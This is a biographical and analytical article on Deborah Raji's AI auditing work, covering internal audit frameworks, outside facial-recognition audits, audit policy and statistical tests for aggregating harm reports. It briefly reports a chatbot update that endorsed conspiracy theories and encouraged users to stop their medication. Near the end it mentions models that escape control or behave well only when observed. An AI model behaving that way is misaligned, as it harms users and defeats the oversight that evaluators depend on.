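At the collection stage the auditors gather the documents, including the smile detector's 2018 model card, from which they learn that a smile does not prove a happy mood. The datasheet for CelebA shows that 77.8 per cent of the people in the dataset are 45 or younger. According to Raji and colleagues, it also shows that 85.8 per cent have darker skin, but they probably swapped two labels, because CelebA is known for the opposite imbalance.

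The auditors then use the list of failures to choose pictures meant to confuse the detector, and test it on them. It does worse for underrepresented groups, which conflicts with Company X's principle of fairness, and it handles faces, which raises privacy concerns. In the last stage the auditors and engineers agree on repairs. They could retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and tell customers how the booth stores their pictures. Company X could approve the product once these conditions are met.

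The other invented client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm might break up a family, and a missed case might leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues concluded that the company might have to stall or even cancel this project.

They did not say who would have the authority to do that. Nobody has to sign any of the documents, and the audit team and company leaders "can" review the repair plan before they decide on a launch, but they don't have to. The auditors have the most power earlier, when they can make a team write missing documents before the audit goes ahead. MIT Technology Review reported that the framework came with advice on winning senior managers' support, so that a product that failed its audit would be held back. Stopping a launch therefore depends on the managers' goodwill. The framework also sets no pass mark. Raji and colleagues asked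 how close to equal a product's error rates should be and left it to the field to develop standards.

There seems to be no public record of Google or any other company taking a product through all five stages of SMACTR. Both cases in the paper are invented, and later researchers have mostly assessed the framework's design rather than its use. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) rates SMACTR as a repeatable audit workflow with clear stages, roles and documents, but that is not evidence that anyone follows it. Some companies may have used it without saying so, since they rarely publish internal audits.

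### The Partnership on AI and AI Now

Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI from June 2019 to January 2020. Besides the audit framework, she worked on ABOUT ML (Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles), which the Computer History Museum's *Deborah Raji* describes as an effort to formalise how people document machine learning. As its name suggests, the project covered a system's whole life, not just the finished model. Raji and Jingying Yang presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2019. The Partnership on AI still tracks what companies disclose. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, it warned that 13 model providers were making uneven progress in public while more information moved out of public view.

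In October 2019 Raji began a year as a technology fellow at AI Now, a research institute at New York University. For a few weeks she also held her posts at Google and the Partnership on AI. The paper on internal audits came out after she had left Google. Change there had been slow, and she worried that the cost of removing bias put companies off. MIT Technology Review gave this as one reason she left industry.

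At AI Now, Raji worked on facial recognition and accountability policy. She and Genevieve Fried wrote *About Face*, a survey of how researchers evaluate facial recognition. Raji also argued publicly for regulation. When Radical AI interviewed her in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had just restricted their sales of the technology. She welcomed this but said, "I will never rely on corporate self-regulation". Her reasons came partly from her own audits, after which companies improved on the task that outsiders had tested but not on others. Outsiders could also test only a few companies, and she was more worried about influential vendors that offered the public no interface to test. She therefore wanted lawmakers to use the results from the companies that auditors could reach to write rules for all companies.

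She also thought facial recognition could do harm even when it was accurate. One of her examples was a rent-controlled apartment complex in Brooklyn, where a landlord wanted to install it against most tenants' wishes. The tenants worried about being misidentified, but by her account they worried more that the system would give the landlord extra control over their lives, which better accuracy would not have prevented. An internal audit could in principle have caught the problem, since it includes an ethical review of who would suffer from a product even if it worked. But to act on that finding, the landlord's supplier would have had to turn down a sale.

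### Inside or outside

Raji claims that outside audits can hold companies to account in ways internal ones can't, and her own experience fits this. By her account, Clarifai did not act on her warning, while the three companies she retested at MIT had improved after an outside audit. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because she was an intern with no mandate at Clarifai, and the Google framework would give internal auditors a recognised role, a procedure and a hearing with management.

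Internal auditors also share their employer's interests, as Raji and her colleagues admitted. They measure products against principles the company wrote for itself, and they depend on the company for their jobs. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules. Neither case was about a product audit, but both could have discouraged employees from telling Google to delay a launch.

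The case for internal audits rests on access and timing. Companies often protect training data and earlier versions of a model as trade secrets, and even published code is of limited use to outsiders. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports an outside audit of a social network's partly published code, and lists questions the auditors could not settle because they could not talk to engineers or see undisclosed settings. An insider could often have settled these by asking.

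Timing matters most when the harm is irreversible. An outside audit of face software can embarrass a company into fixing it, so later customers get a better product. With the child abuse software, an outsider might find the fault only after the authorities had separated families because of it. Outsiders may not be able to examine some systems at all. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers increasingly use highly capable models internally, with limited outside oversight.

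Raji and colleagues didn't think companies should have to choose between internal and outside audits, and suggested that outside auditors could later use the internal auditors' documents. This works only if the company hands them over. Raji and colleagues borrowed the idea of keeping auditable design records from medical device makers, which American law requires to keep them, but Google had no such duty at the time. Without that duty, an internal audit may well improve a product, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of it. In early 2021 Raji told RE•WORK that her next project, at Mozilla, would study how policy helps or hinders both kinds of auditor.

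## Independent auditing, the Berkeley doctorate and public policy

In October 2020 Raji began a one-year fellowship with the Algorithmic Justice League. On her CV, she describes her projects there as designing reporting systems for "harms discovery", or finding out what an audit should look for. In the face audits, she and Buolamwini had known what to test because both had run into related faults themselves, but most people can't tell whether a refusal or an error is bad luck or part of a pattern.

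She also became a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which paid her $120,000 a year. In 2022 she received a separate $500,000 grant from the MacArthur Foundation and started leading Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling team, with three research collaborators and two assistants. The team helped Mozilla choose what to fund, including eight teams building audit tools in 2023. According to her CV, the fellowship ended in 2025, though some online biographies still list her as a fellow.

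### What outside auditors lack

By the early 2020s companies were selling AI audits without any agreement on what an audit had to include. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022), Raji, Buolamwini and three co-authors tried to map the field. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and sent a survey to contacts at every organisation. Meredith Whittaker of AI Now told them that AI auditing was still "sort of an aspirational category".

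Of the 152 people who answered the survey, only 56 had taken part in an audit. Twelve said they audited their own employer's systems, 16 said they were contractors and 11 said they were independent auditors. Only one of the ten interviews was with an independent auditor, a journalist. Ninety responses came from the United States, while only one auditor each came from Africa, Asia and South America. The survey is therefore better evidence of what American researchers and advocates wanted than of how independent auditors worked.

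Two makers of hiring software had already used the word "audit" loosely. pymetrics paid academics to examine its code and marketed the result as a third-party audit, although several of its own employees were co-authors. HireVue hired a consultancy, then required readers of the final report to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues wanted the law to require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against defined standards and disclose the main findings. Companies would also have to tell people when an algorithm was making decisions about them. Auditors would involve the groups most at risk and consider reports of real harm, and an official body would evaluate and perhaps accredit the auditors. Accreditation could stop companies from hiring unqualified auditors who favor them, but it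 might well have excluded Raji too, since she was an undergraduate intern when she ran her 2018 audit.

Raji's Mozilla team offered a way around this in *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024). They thought certification suited auditors working under contract, and left volunteers free to choose their own targets and methods. They also required auditors to be independent only of the engineers who built the system, so a company's own audit team could qualify, as in the procedure Raji had helped write at Google.

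The distinction between contractors and volunteers matters for audit laws. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo audits by "independent auditors", but the platforms hire and pay them. An academic or journalist studying the same platform gains nothing from that requirement. Birhane and colleagues noted that such outsiders struggle to get the information they need and have no special legal protection. They also risk retaliation and attacks on their methods when they publish. Amazon, for example, attacked Raji and Buolamwini's methods.

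Raji has therefore campaigned for rights of access. She gave a keynote on the subject at a Stanford conference in 2021, and since June 2022 she has worked with the law professor Daniel Ho at Stanford RegLab on proposals for regulating audits. Her Mozilla team sent the European Commission comments on Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from large platforms. The Commission cited the comments in its report on the detailed rules, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration cited another of the team's submissions in its report on AI accountability. The citations don't show that the advice changed anything, but Article 40 is close to what Raji has been asking for. However, it covers only platforms and search engines, not the software used by hospitals or lenders.

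Access also doesn't make anyone act on a finding. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 by going through conference proceedings and searching two digital libraries for words such as "audit", "bias" and "fairness". They added examples from journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Only some of the audits led to the results the auditors wanted, such as a redesign, a recall or a ban.

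They divided an audit into four stages: discovering a harm, choosing a standard, measuring performance and communicating the result. Raji and Buolamwini had planned the last stage of the face audits as carefully as the measurements. The collection can't show how often audits succeed, because it includes papers that only discuss auditing as a practice. It also leaves out economics, sociology and general journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, where a prominent audit might well appear.

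### The doctorate and her current work

Raji began her doctorate in 2021 under Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley professor who works on machine learning and statistics. Her CV lists 2026 as the expected completion date, but there is no public sign that she has finished. On her website she describes the degree as in progress, as did the University of Toronto when it announced a talk she gave there in March 2026. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of Berkeley theses posted in June, doesn't include hers, although it may be incomplete.

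Her other known current post is a fellowship at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American coalition of rights groups. Since 2023 she has also advised its Center for Civil Rights and Technology. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026) describes the center as combining research and education with advocacy on subjects such as AI and privacy.

At Berkeley she has worked increasingly on how to tell whether an AI system works. In 2021 she co-wrote two papers criticising how researchers use benchmarks, and in spring 2025 she and Recht taught a graduate course on evaluating machine learning. Her opening question for a talk that January, announced in University of Toronto Engineering Science's *Deborah Raji (EngSci 1T8 + PEY)*, was what it means for machine learning to work. She thought it had become clear how hard it is to predict a model's behaviour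 once many people depend on it.

### Finding a pattern in individual reports

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), written with Recht and two other Berkeley researchers, Raji returned to the problem she had worked on at the Algorithmic Justice League. An applicant rejected by a bank can't see the other applicants' files. The researchers examined whether, if people reported such rejections to a database, its administrator could find out which groups the bank was treating worse.

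Dai and colleagues compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system, because a simple count of reports would usually be higher for larger groups. In an invented example, young women make up 10 per cent of a bank's applicants and send 20 per cent of the reports, so they are overrepresented by a factor of 2.

The bank may be harming them more often, or they may simply be readier to report. The two effects multiply:

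share of reports ÷ share of applicants = relative risk × relative readiness to report

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Readiness to report is the group's number of reports per case of harm divided by the average number, so false reports raise it too. If young women are at most 1.25 times as ready to report as the average applicant, their relative risk is at least 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6, which means the bank is harming them at least 60 per cent more often than average.

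This calculation treats the shares as exact, but a surplus in a small number of reports could be due to chance. An administrator who runs an ordinary statistical test after every report has many opportunities to raise a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore use tests that remain valid however often the administrator checks.

The method they favour works like a series of bets. For each group, the administrator starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are fair if the group's overrepresentation is exactly at a limit chosen in advance. If it is at or below the limit, the administrator can't expect to make money, so large winnings are evidence that the overrepresentation is above the limit.

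With a limit of 2, the young women in the example would have to send more than 20 per cent of the reports. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.4 when a report comes from them and by 0.9 when it doesn't. At exactly 20 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If they send 40 per cent, the money typically grows by about 7 per cent per report. The real test adjusts the size of the bets as it goes.

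The administrator flags a group when its dollar has grown to a fixed sum, here $290. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of wrongly flagging any of them is therefore at most 29 in 290, or 10 per cent. If the dollar grows by 7 per cent per report, it takes about 80 reports to reach $290.

Dai and colleagues first tried this on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), an American government database, and the researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They replayed the reports in their original order with a limit of 2. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on May 8. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected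 group. The replay benefited from hindsight because Dai and colleagues already knew to look at myocarditis, although an administrator might have got the same idea from doctors' case studies in early 2021.

Mortgages were harder to test because Dai and colleagues had real data on 183,000 applicants to three large American lenders in 2019 but no reports of harm, so they simulated the reports. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income, and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. In one simulation, rejected applicants with healthy finances reported 90 per cent of the time and those in the worst financial position 10 per cent. In another, they reversed these rates, so most people with the best grounds for complaint did not report. The table gives averages over 100 runs of the betting test.

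| Limit on overrepresentation | Reports needed, healthy finances report most | Relative risk of first flagged group | Reports needed, poor finances report most | Relative risk of first flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 | 403 | 1.65 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1.77 | 718 | 1.68 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 1.82 | 1,688 | 1.71 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (one run had no result after 40,000) | 1.98 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

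On average, the first groups flagged had actually suffered 65 to 98 per cent more of these refusals than applicants as a whole. With a higher limit, the test flagged groups that had been treated somewhat worse, but it needed far more reports. A quicker, approximate test was less reliable. With a limit of 1.6 and the reversed reporting rates, it needed only 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05.

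The weakest part of the method is its assumption about how readily people report harm, which the reports can't confirm. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination. In the simulation with reversed rates, one group sent 2.7 times the average number of reports per case of harm. Such a group could be overrepresented by a factor of 2 while suffering less harm than average. An organised campaign could have the same effect. A group whose members were afraid to report might never reach the limit, however much the system harmed them.

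The administrator also needs to know the make-up of everyone who used the system. American lenders have to publish data on mortgage applications, but few AI companies publish anything comparable about their users. An outsider using this method would often need the access that Raji has been trying to secure by law.

### Who would act on the reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025; revised June 2026) extended the idea beyond unequal treatment. Its main example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Users complained online that the chatbot had started to endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter helped by showing how many people shared the complaint.

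Around the same time, Reddit users described relatives and partners who had developed "spiritual delusions" through long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI announced no comparable remedy. Dai and colleagues think one reason may be that these posts read as individual stories, though they accept that the problem was also more complex and couldn't be solved by withdrawing one update.

Dai and colleagues propose that someone collect reports about a particular system, analyse them together and act when they reveal a serious pattern. American banks already have to answer complaints that customers send through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the process deals with each complaint separately. The researchers knew of no enforcement or new law that had come from the bureau's complaint database. The officials who run VAERS do look for vaccine side effects that turn up unusually often, and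 have found several that way.

The company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run such a system. An outside body would have to rely on the press or the courts, as outside auditors do. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers used a Mozilla browser extension to report YouTube recommendations they regretted. Mozilla's researchers found that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded in public but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. Drivers had more success with FairFare, a project that pooled data on ride-hailing pay. The project helped them organise and influenced legislation.

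Dai and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that does all this for AI. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different products, which makes it hard to learn much about any one product.

### Policy work and the argument about AI risk

Raji has also worked with governments on risks from the most advanced models. In 2023 she was a delegate to the UK's AI Safety Summit and took part in the first of Senator Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums. In 2024 she attended the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in 2025 she joined an advisory group at Canada's AI safety institute. She co-wrote the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which covers possible loss of control over AI as well as bias and privacy.

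That year she also co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned. It recommended legal protection for outside evaluators and a system for reporting adverse events, two ideas close to her own work. Both reports had many authors, so they are weak evidence of her own views.

Raji stated her own priority in the title of her 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, "AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future". In the abstract of her 2026 Toronto talk, she warned of "a growing gap between what AI systems promise and what they deliver" and of the harm this gap does to people. She also appears in Daniel Roher's documentary about hopes and fears for AI, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026).

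There is a good case for starting with present harms, because an auditor can find and interview people harmed by a faulty program in a hospital or welfare office, and can check whether a repair worked. Predictions about much more powerful systems are harder to test. They can also make AI companies look impressive, and a lawmaker who worries that AI will become too capable may not ask whether the product on sale works at all.

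People concerned about catastrophic risk can accept all of this and still object to putting future systems second, because reports arrive after the harm. A few hundred unfair mortgage refusals are harmful, but the bank can reconsider those applications. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped its developer's control, the first report might come too late. The public may also be unable to report problems with models that developers use only inside their own companies.

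"Imagined" was also a fairer word in 2023 than it is now. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are in everyday use, and companies test new models for deception and for the ability to help with biological weapons. Alexander Pan, in Raji's department, wrote the dissertation "Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents", which is on the 2026 list of Berkeley theses. Misalignment means that a system pursues something its makers did not intend.

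Some of Raji's methods partly answer the objection. Engineers can run simulations and pilot experiments before a wide release, and outside evaluators need access and legal protection whether they are testing for biased lending or dangerous biological capabilities. But a small pilot is unlikely to reveal a rare failure, and a model that behaves well only when observed could pass it. For such systems, people worried about catastrophe want developers to show evidence of safety before release, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Raji's comparison with bridges supports this demand, since an engineer has to show that a bridge will hold before anyone drives across it.
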